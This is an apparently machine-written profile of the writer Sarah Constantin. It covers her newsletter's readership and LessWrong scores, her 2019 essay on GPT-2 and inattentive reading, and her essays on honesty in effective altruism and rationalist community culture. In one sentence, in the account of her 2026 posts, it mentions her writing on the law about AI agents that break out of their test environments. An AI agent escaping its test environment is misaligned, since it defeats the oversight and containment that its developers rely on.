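# Sarah Constantin's Rough Diamonds: Its Readers and Its Place Among Rationalist Blogs

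## Constantin's blogs and who reads them

Sarah Constantin is a mathematician and machine-learning practitioner who writes *Rough Diamonds*, a free Substack newsletter, and earlier wrote the WordPress blog Otium. Her subjects range from cancer drugs to the colours of each season's fashion collections. People who follow the debate over artificial intelligence and its risks know her for a few essays: a 2019 essay on the language model GPT-2 and inattentive reading, several on honesty and institutions, and "Why I Am Not An AI Doomer", from April 2023. ("AI doomer" is an informal name for someone who thinks advanced AI is likely to kill or disempower humanity.) She publicly withdrew much of the "Doomer" essay in May 2024.

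Constantin's readers come mainly from the rationalist blogosphere, a loose network of blogs and forums about reasoning, science and AI risk that grew up around the forum LessWrong and the blog Slate Star Codex. The number of readers is much harder to determine.

### A career in applied machine learning

Constantin writes on the About page of an older blog that she earned her first degree at Princeton in 2010 and a doctorate in applied harmonic analysis at Yale in 2015. That field began with breaking signals into simple waves, and it now provides tools for finding structure in large datasets. According to the profile *Sarah Constantin* on the longevity site Lifespan.io, her doctoral work applied manifold learning to systems biology. Manifold learning looks for a simple shape underlying data with very many variables.

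Constantin then worked in industry. She did data science at Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to companies and governments, and machine learning at Recursion Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company, and Starsky Robotics, which was developing self-driving trucks. She also founded two ventures in the biology of ageing. LRI, a nonprofit that has since closed, funded research into extending lifespan, and Daphnia Labs was a startup that used machine learning to screen for drugs that affect ageing in living animals. In the newsletter's About text, reproduced on Newsletterly's *Rough Diamonds* page, Constantin writes that LRI found that ground-up pineal glands do not make mice live longer, despite Soviet researchers' hopes. According to the same text, she later worked on AI-controlled factories at Nanotronics.

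None of these jobs was in AI safety. Constantin writes about AI from her experience trying to make it work on other people's data, and that experience accounts for a good part of her standing on LessWrong.

### From Otium to *Rough Diamonds*

Constantin's essays that other writers cited most before 2020 appeared on Otium. On the About page of her second early blog, she named two recurring themes: deep dives into the scientific literature on whatever she was curious about, and reflections on how to think well. Both themes carried over to Substack. The newsletter directory Reletter has an entry for *Rough Diamonds*, from about the end of 2024, that lists 113 issues on a weekly schedule. At that rate, the first issue would have appeared some time in 2022.

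Biology and medicine are the most common subjects on Rough Diamonds. Of twelve posts from April to July 2024, six were about these subjects, including a two-part look at a gene therapy from the company Minicircle and a two-part piece on what happens when a neuron fires. Two others were about AI, two were philosophical, and one explained a machine that detects fentanyl. A year later, five of eight consecutive posts formed a series on the neuroscience of consciousness.

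In her fashion posts, Constantin has tallied the colours in ready-to-wear shows twice a year since the spring/summer 2024 collections. Lately she has used a script that passes runway photographs to a language model for scoring. In 2026 she also wrote about the law on AI agents that break out of their test environments, an app she had built with Claude to digest the day's news from Twitter, and how her instincts when evaluating grants differ from other people's.

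The post that draws most directly on her career is *The Great Data Integration Schlep*, from September 2024. In it, Constantin describes the work needed before anyone can apply AI, or even ordinary statistics, to a manufacturer's records. Someone must obtain the data, digitise whatever is on paper, put it all into a consistent format, and set up the computers to store and query it. Each step is slow. She had heard that one large aerospace manufacturer kept its quality tests as scans of handwritten forms. Another company required would-be vendors to spend more than $1 million on a secure room before it would close a sale. At one of Palantir's customers, a data science department of about ten people produced a single risk score, and the manager who received it threw it away because he did not believe in probabilities between zero and one.

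From this Constantin forecast that once models have used up what public internet data can offer, their economic effect will depend on private business data, and that access to it "moves at the speed of human adaptation", as the adoption of computers did. She granted that language models should help clean the data, but when she tried the 2024 versions of ChatGPT and Claude, getting them to reformat a file took longer than writing the script herself. That detail is now more dated than the rest of her argument, because models can do software tasks that would take a skilled person a day, but writing software does not resolve a department head's reluctance to hand over data.

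### LessWrong and the neighbouring blogs

LessWrong is a self-described "community blog devoted to refining the art of rationality". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI, founded it in 2009, and it has become one of the main places where researchers discuss AI safety in public. Readers vote each post up or down, and its net score, or "karma", appears beside the title. Votes from users with more karma of their own count for more.

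The psychiatrist Scott Alexander wrote Slate Star Codex from 2013 to 2020, covering medicine, social science, politics and AI. He has continued it on Substack since 2021 as Astral Codex Ten, which has one of the largest audiences of any blog in the network. Zvi Mowshowitz, a former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, writes Don't Worry About the Vase, where he now mostly publishes long, frequent digests of AI news with commentary.

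These sites share readers partly because the same posts appear on more than one of them. Mowshowitz and Constantin both crosspost from their own sites to the forum LessWrong. A *Rough Diamonds* post may therefore have two separate sets of readers, one leaving likes on Substack and the other voting on LessWrong.

### Likes on Substack

Neither Constantin nor Substack appears to have published a subscriber count, and Reletter shows its figure only to paying customers. Reletter lists *Rough Diamonds* at number 223 in one of Substack's charts but doesn't name the chart, so the rank means little. The remaining measures are likes and comments, which the blog's archive page in July 2024 showed for the twelve most recent posts.

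| Post | Date (2024) | Likes | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplex Gene Editing | 16 July | 12 | 3 |
| Superbabies | 11 July | 28 | 9 |
| The Incredible Fentanyl-Detecting Machine | 28 June | 34 | 5 |
| Fine-Tuning LLMs For Style Transfer | 14 June | 61 | 25 |
| Rethinking AI | 24 May | 43 | 15 |
| Status Update | 17 May | 14 | 4 |
| Normativity and Anti-Normativity | 3 May | 79 | 39 |
| Bad News for Minicircle | 23 April | 29 | 6 |
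| Minicircle Follistatin Gene Therapy | 19 April | 25 | 11 |
| What Really Happens When A Neuron Fires? (Part 2) | 12 April | 11 | 0 |
| Contribution | 11 April | 13 | 5 |
| What Really Happens When A Neuron Fires? (Part 1) | 9 April | 23 | 1 |

The posts had a median of 26.5 likes. The two plainly about AI came second and third, with 61 and 43 likes, behind a philosophical essay on norms and the people who resist them. Together, these three posts drew about half of all the likes and nearly two thirds of the comments. The six posts on biology and medicine had a median of 24 likes, and none reached 30.

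Two AI posts are weak evidence that readers come for the AI and philosophy and only tolerate the posts on neurons, and the other philosophical piece, "Contribution", got only 13 likes. A post's age also matters. The post on multiplex gene editing was the newest on the page and had had little time to collect likes, but the second neuron post had been up for three months, so age doesn't explain its low count.

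A like shows that someone read, or at least opened, the post and wanted to show approval. Many subscribers read a newsletter in their email and never click anything, and the share who do click varies between newsletters, so 26 likes can't be converted into a number of readers. Likes are more useful for comparing posts by the same author, though they favour posts that readers can agree or disagree with over explanatory ones, such as an account of neurotransmission.

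Later figures fall in the same range. Reletter's entry shows four posts from autumn 2024 with 13 to 45 likes. In September 2025, eight posts on the home page of Constantin's *Rough Diamonds* (2025) had 6 to 44 likes, and the post with 6 was sixteen hours old. The two posts with 44 were a proposal for research on broad-spectrum cancer treatments and an account of building a dispute-resolution app with Claude, so biomedicine can do as well as AI when Constantin is proposing something. The first part of the consciousness series got 37 likes, and no later part got more than 19. The median across all twenty-four posts is between 23 and 24 likes, and none reached a hundred.

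### Scores on LessWrong

Constantin is far more prominent on LessWrong. GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to the forum, ranks the posts of 2024 by score. Her "What Goes Without Saying", from 20 December, is 22nd with 356 points, the highest known score for any of her crossposts. *The Great Data Integration Schlep* is 43rd with 279. According to *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, people wrote 4,826 posts on LessWrong that year, so "What Goes Without Saying" is in the top half of one per cent and *The Great Data Integration Schlep* is in the top one per cent. Mowshowitz, who posts there much more often, has one post in the top fifty, a piece on online sports gambling with 291 points.

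Some votes count for several points, so 356 points may represent well under 356 voters. The comparison also sets Constantin's two best results of the year against an ordinary run of Substack posts. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that her most successful posts get a much larger response on the forum than in the newsletter.

"What Goes Without Saying" drew 29 comments and the data integration post 20, well below the median of 59 for the fifty highest-scoring posts. Only five of the fifty drew fewer than Constantin's two. Mowshowitz's gambling post was typical, with 61. Readers seem to have approved of Constantin's posts but found little in them to argue about, whereas posts on AI strategy with similar scores often drew more than a hundred comments.

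LessWrong also holds a yearly review, in which users vote on which posts from the year before last have held up. Of the 4,826 posts from 2024, 196 received at least one review and a positive vote total. GreaterWrong shows one review for "What Goes Without Saying" and none for the data integration post, so the data integration post was not among the 196, despite its many points.

A LessWrong moderator did "curate" the post, picking it out for all the site's readers. The moderator explained in the comments that it gave a concrete picture of how AI would affect the economy in the near future, and that the site wanted more pieces in which people with long experience of an industry describe its details. The moderator took the post to be first-hand reporting more than research.

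The comments under that post are also the best evidence of who these readers are. One commenter, a software engineer at a clinical research company, described doctors insisting on the option "Investigator Decision" in a form when the standard code is "Physician Decision", which means someone will have to convert it later. Another had spent eighteen months at a quantitative hedge fund and said that even data from specialist vendors needed a lot of cleaning. Others had handled data in schools or worked for large software companies. Most of them recognised the problem, and their disagreements were about the forecast. One thought that companies already understood the value of their data and that AI would speed up the cleaning itself, so the delay would last a few years at most. Another thought that a sufficiently capable AI could run its own experiments and bypass existing companies altogether.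 These are technical professionals with an interest in how fast AI will change things. However, commenters are a small and talkative part of any audience, and a post about corporate data will attract people who work with it.

### Podcasts, conferences and recommendations

Popular LessWrong posts also reach listeners through the site's podcast, which narrates every curated post and every post with at least 125 points. In July 2024 it carried *Superbabies*, Constantin's survey of what it would take to create a genetically enhanced child, so the post had either been curated or reached 125 points. The Substack version had 28 likes. The Nonlinear Library, which turns rationalist and effective altruist writing into audio, also narrated the post. The topic had a following on LessWrong, where "How to Make Superbabies", a post by other writers, reached 637 points in February 2025, according to GreaterWrong.

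Constantin also meets these readers in person. At the end of *Rethinking AI*, the May 2024 post in which she revised her views on AI, she told readers that she would be at LessOnline and Manifest and would love to talk. LessOnline is a gathering for writers and readers of LessWrong and related blogs, and Manifest is a conference about forecasting and prediction markets that draws many of the same people. Talks at LessOnline, including one by the LessWrong user Gene Smith, gave Constantin the idea for *Superbabies*.

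Substack lets a newsletter recommend others, and by September 2025 *Rough Diamonds* recommended 25. They include Ozy Brennan's Thing of Things, a long-standing rationalist blog, but also Luca Turin on perfume and a couple who review books. The list is a guide to Constantin's tastes but not to which newsletters send her readers.

Outside her blogs, Constantin reaches a smaller audience through talks and panels. The Foresight Institute's *Sarah Constantin* page collects recordings of her appearances at the institute, a nonprofit that promotes longevity research, nanotechnology and other emerging technologies. The earliest are a 2019 panel on biotech investing and a 2020 talk on therapies for the ageing immune system. The latest, from July 2025, is about how language models can speed up biotechnology.

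## The GPT-2 essay on reading without attention

Constantin published *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* on Otium on 25 February 2019, within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2. GPT-2 is a language model, a program trained on about eight million web pages to predict the next word of a text. By repeating that prediction, it can continue a given opening for several paragraphs. Constantin wrote about OpenAI's published samples and what people's reactions to them implied, rather than about the machine learning.

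Constantin claimed that much of what people read and say involves no reasoning, and that machines at the time generally could not reason explicitly. The first claim has held up much better than the second.

### From skimming to intelligence

Constantin begins with her own experience of reading OpenAI's GPT-2 samples, which included a press release about the discovery of unicorns, a news story about stolen nuclear material and a speech by a resurrected John F. Kennedy. When she skimmed them, they all looked normal, and she would not have guessed that a program had written them. OpenAI admitted that it had picked out good samples, so GPT-2's typical output would probably have fooled her less often.

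When she read with focus, the same texts stopped making sense. In the unicorn sample, a scientist names the animals "Ovid's Unicorn" after their distinctive horn, but Ovid was a Roman poet whose name has nothing to do with horns. The word "unicorn" also implies a single horn, yet the next sentence calls the animals four-horned. Later, the text suggests that unicorns may have arisen when a human met a unicorn, which assumes that unicorns already existed. The grammar is fine throughout, and the words are the ones you would expect in a report of a new species. The statements don't fit together, but a reader will miss this unless they keep one statement in mind while reading the next.

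Constantin concluded that OpenAI could now "pass the Turing test against humans on autopilot". In Alan Turing's test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. GPT-2 could have passed if the judge was skimming, though it would have failed with an alert one. Constantin wrote that it would fool her too unless she made an effort.

She also knew a few people who could find nothing wrong with the samples even when asked to look for flaws. She offered this as further evidence, but it doesn't fit her argument well. Someone told to look for flaws is presumably trying to concentrate. If such a reader still accepts a four-horned unicorn, inattention can't be the whole explanation, and practice in checking whether sentences contradict each other may matter as much.

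Constantin ends by extending the argument from reading to intelligence. She had interviewed job applicants who all struck her as bright, but most of them could not solve a simple maths problem, and those who could had seemed no brighter in conversation. She had also taught schoolteachers who did very badly on her maths tests but were witty and warm after class. Evidently, people can lack whatever such tests measure and still make a good impression. So if human intelligence means the ability to tell whether an argument makes sense, a person or a program without it can still write in a style that fools an inattentive reader.

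One reader objected that the title confuses a passing state with a capacity. Someone who is skimming can stop at any moment and start thinking, which GPT-2 could not do. The criticism is fair, but Constantin's argument needs only the weaker claim that people often don't use their capacity to reason and that others don't notice.

### Babbling and effortful attention

Constantin took part of this from the economist Robin Hanson. In *Better Babblers*, Hanson treats knowing how to write as knowing which words go with which. Low-order correlations concern which word tends to follow the last one or two, while higher-order correlations depend on much more of the preceding text. Some of the higher-order correlations come from what Hanson calls deep structures of knowledge, which no table of word frequencies captures. After eighteen years of grading essays, he thought that the median student learned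 mostly low-order correlations. Such students usually give the wrong answer when an exam question is written so that a familiar word association misleads them. Hanson called talk based on low-order correlations "babbling" and found it in small talk, inspirational lectures and pundits' discussions of quantum mechanics.

Hanson expected machines to get better at babbling and people to respond by changing how they talk. They might place more value on talk that makes deep sense, or they might instead cultivate very personal styles or the ironic insider talk common on Twitter. Constantin applied the idea to reading, arguing that if fluent nonsense becomes easy to produce, people need to know when they are taking it in.

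Constantin calls what skimming lacks effortful attention, meaning focused thought that takes exertion to sustain. She had set the idea out in *Distinctions in Types of Thought* (2017), drawing on the psychologist William James. In a well-known experiment, people using effortful attention to count the passes in a basketball game fail to notice a gorilla on the court, though noticing it would have taken no effort. A person can also be absorbed in something without making this kind of effort, as when a pianist playing a familiar piece hears nothing else in the room. In the later essay, Constantin suggested that explicit reasoning seems to be a subset of effortful attention.

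In 2017 Constantin guessed that neural networks were doing the effortless kind of thinking, because they were good at what people do without effort, such as recognising patterns and learning movements. She also gave a reason to doubt that they would reason well. In people, systematic thought usually involves effortful attention, which seems to require awareness, and machine-learning systems were not aware. She said she didn't know whether these conditions held in principle or only happened to hold in humans, and she denied believing that machines would never think as people do.

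The most important objection had already appeared in the comments on the LessWrong version of *Distinctions in Types of Thought*. One reader thought that researchers had by then tried all the parts of intelligence, but had not integrated them well enough or tried them at a large enough scale. In reply, a commenter who appears to be Constantin described her own view as "not that strongly held". The discussion then turned to a paper in which a neural network answered questions about pictures. The same commenter was impressed until she noticed that the researchers had trained the network on the programs for computing the answers as well as on the answers. She pointed out that people learn from what others do and write, and never get a copy of the procedure running in someone else's brain.

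### "Default to null"

While reading GPT-2 samples for the 2019 essay, Constantin noticed that her attention varied. She was interested in a passage on Spanish history and saw at once that it was absurd, but her eyes glazed over at one about video games, which seemed unobjectionable. She suggested using GPT-2 to test how closely one is reading.

She also proposed a rule, "default to null", under which a passage you don't understand should not change your beliefs. She thought most people instead assume that such a passage is true and that they are at fault for not understanding it, a habit she called "default to humility". But failing to understand a sound paragraph feels exactly the same as failing to understand a meaningless one.

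The rule is sensible for anonymous text but too strict elsewhere. A patient who can't follow a specialist's explanation of why two drugs must not be combined should still avoid combining them, because the specialist's reliability is evidence that the advice is right. The rule also helps readers reject nonsense, but it doesn't protect them from an article that is fluent, consistent and wrong, because they can follow it without trouble. This limit matters more now than in 2019, since current models rarely contradict themselves from one sentence to the next. Constantin hoped that if only focused thought could detect a bot, people would learn to notice when they were on autopilot. Focused readers often can't detect a bot any more, but the habit of noticing is still useful whoever wrote the text.

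### Objections from readers

The first commenter on the blog disputed the inference from maths to intelligence. The commenter argued that most people have a single connected picture of the world, but use it informally and treat maths as a special skill for special occasions. Deep formal knowledge of a subject takes them more effort to build than it is worth, so they improvise in exams. On this account, Hanson's students could reason well about matters they cared about.

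Constantin replied that she had meant arithmetic, not graduate-level mathematics. She wrote that schoolteachers generally could not add fractions and that most job applicants with advanced degrees in biology could not say which of two probabilities was larger. She thought arithmetic and the ability to follow a chain of argument were central to what separates humans from other mammals. Telling friend from foe is subtle too, but she expected other primates to be very good at it. Her reply answers the point about maths but only part of the point about world models, because someone who can't add fractions can still notice that an animal with one horn doesn't have four.

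Another reader explained why even a person with a sound world model might miss the contradictions. People reading quickly don't see a repeated "the", because the mind corrects small errors before they reach awareness. It may correct meaning in the same way, leaving a skimmer with a more coherent story than the one GPT-2 wrote. If so, skimming is less mindless than Constantin supposed. Her practical warning still applies, because the reader ends up believing something that isn't in the text.

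Several readers were surprised by Constantin's remark that she could not tell from casual conversation how intelligent someone was. One found judging intelligence as easy as seeing who was tall, and remembered that first impressions of new classmates had usually matched how the school later sorted them by ability, though this reader admitted that memory is selective. Constantin conceded that she had probably assumed her experience was more universal than it is. She suggested that people who can tell ask probing questions, while she avoids making anyone uncomfortable when she is trying to be friendly.

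The concession weakens the last step of her argument. Her evidence that people can seem clever without reasoning well came largely from her own impressions of applicants and teachers, and other judges might have been able to tell which of them reasoned well. Her account of skimming also rests on introspection, but it is easier to check, since anyone can skim the unicorn story and then read it again. She proposed a more objective test, to see whether people's success at spotting GPT-2's text varied with brain waves associated with concentration and relaxation.

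### Alexander's dreaming machine

A week earlier, Scott Alexander had written about the same samples on Slate Star Codex, in *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* (2019). He described GPT-2 as a prediction machine of the same general kind as the brain. To predict text about the American Civil War, he argued, it had to learn something about the war, so a model of language becomes, to some degree, a model of the world. Alexander saw the absurdities as clearly as Constantin did, and both quoted a battle scene set in Middle-earth in which the morning mist clears and the day turns to dusk. Alexander found the scene's outline beautiful and its details a mess. He compared it to a dream, in which the brain keeps predicting without input from the senses to correct it, and suggested that GPT-2 and a sleeping brain may produce similar results simply because both are bad prediction machines.

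A machine-learning researcher wrote to Alexander that GPT-2 was only a brute-force pattern matcher that blended up the internet. Alexander answered in a second post that people do the same but blend more finely. He saw only a difference of degree between a plagiarist, who copies a sentence and changes a few words, and someone who understands an idea well enough to put it in any words.

So Constantin and Alexander agreed about what GPT-2 had produced but disagreed about what it lacked. Constantin thought that people have a second, effortful kind of thinking that machine learning had not reached. Alexander thought that GPT-2 was a weak version of one general process, and that a stronger version should make fewer mistakes. But he left some room for Constantin's distinction, remarking that when a sentence turns to gibberish, the brain's automatic predictions fail and "higher level functions"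 take over.

Alexander's piece came first, and Constantin doesn't mention it, but both discuss GPT-2's imitation of an OpenAI statement. Alexander closed with the passage, calling it a boring sentiment except for its source. Constantin criticized its reasoning. The passage says that the system needs no task-specific training data, and then, after "That is", that it has no explicit rules for producing text, though the second claim doesn't restate the first. Alexander may have noticed this and not thought it worth mentioning, but it is just the kind of slip that Constantin said people overlook when reading.

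### Later readers

A LessWrong moderator curated the crosspost of Constantin's essay, and the AI commentary site Skynet Today republished the essay in September 2019. The site's editors added that the argument held equally for the larger versions of GPT-2, which had by then prompted more fearful coverage. Patrick McKenzie, a widely read writer on software and finance, recommended the essay on Twitter in February 2023, about three months after the release of ChatGPT and long after GPT-2 had become obsolete. McKenzie (2023) called it an excellent essay on why people overrate writing with little content, and thought it "extremely relevant to a lot of human writing".

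The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, who keeps an online copy of the essay with its comments, argues in detail for the opposite view of machine reasoning in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). Branwen follows a language model through training and measures its error in bits per character, roughly the information the model still lacks when it guesses the next character. An untrained model's error is eight bits. Learning how common each letter is brings the error down to about five, and learning which words exist brings it to three or four. The model's sentences start to make sense at around two bits. The remaining mistakes, such as describing someone as alive and then as dead ten sentences later, are rare, and each adds only a minute fraction of a bit to the average. People doing the same task get close to 0.7 bits.

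GPT-2's four-horned unicorns are the kind of mistake that a model corrects late in training. Vocabulary and style account for nearly all of a model's score, and contradictions affect it very little, which is why GPT-2 could sound so natural while making so little sense. But once a model has learned the style, it can improve its predictions only by eliminating such errors, and Branwen argued that this would require learning to reason. Branwen had been sceptical of this idea for years, but was persuaded by GPT-3, which was 117 times the size of GPT-2 and could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt.

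### Machine reasoning since 2019

In July 2024 Google DeepMind's system AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. It wrote its proofs in the language of Lean, a program that rejects any step that doesn't follow from what came before, so fluent text with a gap in its logic would have failed. But people first translated the problems into Lean for it, and it took far longer than the contest allows.

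A year later, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind needed no such help. Each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, reading the questions and writing the proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits. By 2026 AI systems had also settled open problems in mathematics.

These results also answer the objection to the picture-question network. The Olympiad sets new problems each year, so nobody could have trained the models on the steps of the answers. The models had learned from many human proofs, as mathematicians do.

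Constantin's statement was about the machine learning of 2019, and it described GPT-2 accurately. She has since come to think that AI will become fully intelligent. But her distinction encouraged the expectation that systems built on pattern recognition would stay on the effortless side of it, and that expectation was wrong. Alexander and Branwen were closer to the truth, though not entirely right. Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for correct solutions, and prediction alone may not have been enough. The 2017 argument that reasoning depends on awareness is harder to defend. Either a system can work out a difficult proof without being aware of anything, or current models have some form of awareness, and we can't tell which from a correct proof.

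## Essays on honesty and institutions, and exchanges with Alexander and Mowshowitz

Two years before the GPT-2 essay, which described how skimming readers accept a paragraph because it sounds right, Constantin wrote that she thought people respected some institutions for much the same reason. In 2017 she criticised communities that read her blog, first effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with donations and careers, and then the rationalists of Berkeley, California. One charity evaluator changed its website as a result, and Constantin took back part of what she had written.

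### "Ra" and the love of vague prestige

In *Ra* (2016), Constantin uses the name of the Egyptian sun god for a habit of mind, "the drive to idealize vagueness and despise clarity". Someone with this habit admires an organisation for being excellent in general, without being able to say what it does well. Such an organisation is typically a firm called something like Acme Corp, with brilliant staff and powerful computers, whose work outsiders can't identify. Her real examples included Google, Enron before its collapse, Ivy League universities and OpenAI, which was then about a year old. She also included effective altruism when it is only "a movement for generic optimal goodness".

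Constantin labelled the essay very speculative and called it mythmaking. Scott Alexander had made this kind of writing popular in 2014 with "Meditations on Moloch", in which a god stands for competition that forces everyone to sacrifice what they value. Constantin contrasted Ra with Moloch, though she wasn't replying to Alexander. In a race to the bottom, each person acts sensibly and the result is bad for everyone, whereas under Ra people throw away things they want and gain nothing by it. For example, they avoid challenging a regulator even when the real legal and reputational risks are small compared with what they lose by staying silent.

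Her best illustration is an argument between a friend and the head of a hedge fund, who ended it with "200 PhDs work for me, so I know what I'm talking about." Agreement from 200 physicists about physics would have been evidence, and employing 200 armed guards would have been a threat. Employing 200 PhDs was neither, and could impress only a listener who believed that collecting credentials gives a person more right to speak.

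Constantin's historical example is Thomas Lamont, a banker at J.P. Morgan in the 1930s. Lamont arranged large loans to militarist Japan and to Mussolini and defended both regimes until he no longer could, apparently because he assumed that people who were gaining power must be good. She thought people like Lamont appear after an institution's founders have gone, when it produces value so reliably that its leaders can get by with vague aims.

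She also described her own lapses. For a while she couldn't work out what it would cost to equip a biology lab because she felt that only credentialed biologists could know. She got past this by trying to find out, and she thought Ra was easy to overcome once a person started asking specific questions.

Some readers on LessWrong found the concept of Ra too vague. One said that you could always tell whether something was Moloch, but that Ra seemed to be a loose cluster, if it was anything. Another suggested defining it more narrowly, as respectability that rests on surface signs of excellence that aren't useful in themselves. This covers the hedge fund and Acme Corp, but it leaves out much that Constantin included, such as politeness that hides one's preferences and anger at people who ask for details. The narrower version is better because it is hard to check whether the wider collection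 of symptoms belongs together when, as Constantin remarked, people very rarely admit to having these feelings.

### Honesty in effective altruism

Constantin published "EA Has A Lying Problem", an essay about effective altruism (EA), on 11 January 2017. Members of the movement had recently criticised an outreach group, Intentional Insights, for bending the truth to gain influence. Constantin argued that the movement as a whole didn't value honesty enough, citing public comments by better-regarded members.

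One of these members was Ben Todd, the head of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. He had been responding to an essay about the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give at least a tenth of one's income to effective charities until retirement. Todd suggested that critics show their posts to the organisation concerned before publishing them. He also said that answering their questions in public might not be worth the organisation's time, since it did little for growth or fundraising. Constantin took him to mean that the organisations didn't want to answer criticism and would prefer not to see it in public. She wrote that Coca-Cola doesn't answer every complaint about its drinks either, but its chief executive doesn't go around shushing critics.

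Her second case was Rob Wiblin, who had taken the pledge and said he would simply "un-take" it if he stopped believing giving 10% was the best choice. The third was Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities to donors. Its website ranked the evidence on leafleting among the strongest for any method of animal advocacy. *Between honesty and perjury* (Hoffman, 2017) says that there was no experimental evidence that leafleting worked and some that it didn't, and that the organisation admitted elsewhere that the evidence was extremely weak.

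Raemon (Raymond Arnold) replied the same day in *Building Cooperative Epistemology* (2017). He roughly agreed with Constantin's main points but objected to the word "lying", which seemed about as accurate as the claims she was complaining about, a serious fault in an essay demanding higher standards.

Another reader, Holly Elmore, raised an objection that would hold even if Constantin had read every quotation correctly. Elmore argued that if winning over "easy marks" brings in more life-saving donations than persuading fewer people more respectfully, then the more respectful approach saves fewer lives, and that Constantin had written as if there were nothing to discuss.

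Constantin answered her critics five days after the essay, in *response to criticism* (2017). She conceded that none of the statements she had quoted was a lie and that "dishonesty" would have been a better word. Todd had explained that critics should contact an organisation to check their facts, not to ask permission, and that 80,000 Hours kept a public page of its mistakes. Constantin withdrew her main charge against him, saying she had been wrong to suggest a deliberate strategy of ignoring criticism, and apologised for exaggerating for effect. But she still thought bloggers had no duty to consult an organisation about things its staff had said in public, because writers who depend on good relations with the people they cover tend to become biased.

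Constantin did not change her position on the pledge. She argued that anyone who sees doubts about the future as no reason to hesitate before making a lifelong promise can't consider the promise very strong. Wiblin had compared the pledge to marriage, which people sometimes leave when staying would do too much harm. The comparison supports her argument, since most people think hard about that possibility before they marry.

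Constantin replied to Elmore that she was a virtue ethicist, for whom honesty is part of living well, and apologised for not saying so earlier. She also offered an argument for people who judge actions only by their results. If everyone exaggerates the merits of a favoured cause and encourages others to exaggerate further, errors grow as prices do in a financial bubble, and a popular bad idea can end up with most of the money. This second argument is the better answer to Elmore, because her example assumes that the donations save lives. If charities overstate their evidence, donors have no good way of knowing whether that assumption is true.

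Constantin's claim about the whole movement was weaker than her claims about individuals. She had picked quotations that had struck her and a few friends as unusually bad, and argued that they were enough to raise suspicion. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the movement was quite honest, because its organisations volunteered more information than they had to and members had challenged all of Constantin's examples at the time. Her quotations show that some prominent people were relaxed about promises and evidence, but she would have needed to compare the movement with other charities to show that it had a special problem.

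### Hoffman's version and the change at Animal Charity Evaluators

Ben Hoffman, a close friend of Constantin who had worked at another effective altruist organisation, made a more careful case for the same conclusion. He distinguished lying from failing to inform people, using an example from Alexander. The New York Times had reported that only a third of economists in a survey thought school vouchers would improve education. The figure was accurate, at 36%, but only 19% had disagreed, so most of the economists with an opinion favoured vouchers. Alexander considered the article misleading, though it contained no false statement.

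Hoffman applied this to Todd's advice. A court can let each side present only the evidence that helps it, because the other side will supply the rest. An organisation that asks more of its critics than of its supporters discourages criticism, so it takes on a duty to publish the evidence against itself. Hoffman thought it good practice to check facts with an organisation before writing about it, whether the article was friendly or hostile, but requiring this only of hostile writers would put an extra burden on critics.

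The comments under Raemon's post contain some evidence that this tax was real. A strong supporter of the movement wrote there that they had several criticisms they would probably never make public, because a version mild enough to be socially safe would lose the original point or take far too long to write.

Animal Charity Evaluators answered in the same thread. It denied any intent to deceive but accepted that it had failed to communicate how uncertain its findings on leafleting were. It put a longer disclaimer at the top of the leafleting page, updated its list of mistakes and removed a calculator that estimated how many animals a donation would spare. It also defended its recommendations, arguing that the evidence for leafleting was not much weaker than for other kinds of animal advocacy and that cost-effectiveness estimates counted towards only one of its seven criteria for judging charities.

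These are the most concrete changes that followed any of Constantin's essays. Other people had complained publicly about the leafleting page since at least 2015, and the staff had repeatedly said they were revising it. The organisation acted only after Constantin published an essay that she soon admitted was exaggerated, which is awkward for her argument that exaggeration isn't worthwhile. Opinion of the essay has remained mixed. Young (2022), in *EA has a lying problem [Link Post]*, called it one of the three or so best criticisms of effective altruism the writer had read, despite disliking the title, and readers voted the recommendation down to minus three points.

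### What the Berkeley rationalists should build

Constantin published *The Craft is Not The Community* in August 2017. The title refers to "The Craft and the Community", a series in which Eliezer Yudkowsky had urged readers to develop the art of rationality together. Constantin thought his approach combined two jobs that need different kinds of groups.

Some groups exist for the well-being of their members. They have to make people feel welcome, and taking part should be enjoyable in itself. Other groups exist to achieve something in the outside world, and these must be able to reject people for incompetence. A family has to take you in when your life goes wrong, but Tesla and MIT couldn't function if they had to do the same.

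Constantin believed that the Berkeley rationalists were doing well at the first job. They had set up shared houses and were planning a co-housing development and a centre for home-educated children. She lived on a street with friends as neighbours and valued a community whose core principle, in practice, was "unconditional tolerance of weirdos". She thought they were doing badly at projects aimed at the rest of the world. She advised people with such projects to pursue them elsewhere, in small teams chosen for competence, and to judge themselves by what they published or shipped. She was working in drug development, at a company that needed good biologists and engineers regardless of who their friends were. She said AI research also gained nothing from recruiting mainly within one social circle.

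Constantin had supported her argument by recalling that members of the community did no better than other educated people on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. But respondents to LessWrong's 2012 survey had done significantly better on questions about cognitive bias than the participants in the original studies. She added this correction to the essay and allowed that the community might be more rational than average. The correction doesn't undermine her main argument, because people who do well on puzzles may still be bad at running a project together.

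Zvi Mowshowitz responded with a post, *What Is Rationalist Berkley's Community Culture* (2017). He accepted Constantin's description of Berkeley but was horrified by it, writing, "The rationalists took on Berkeley, and Berkeley won." He agreed with her premise that a group's culture consists of what it actually rewards and punishes, and concluded that people in a community that rewards tolerance and comfortable living will stop trying to save the world. He cited the investor Paul Graham, who had written in 2008 that every city sends its residents a message, and that Berkeley's message was to live better. He argued that talented rationalists were weakening groups in other cities by leaving them for a place that would make them less ambitious.

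Constantin's remedy was for ambitious people to take their projects out of the community, but he wanted the community to recover its purpose. He thought members should at least sympathise with Yudkowsky's central essays and want to learn the reasoning skills in them, though newcomers could have a year or two to get there. They didn't all need to work on saving the world, but they should give the highest honour to those who did.

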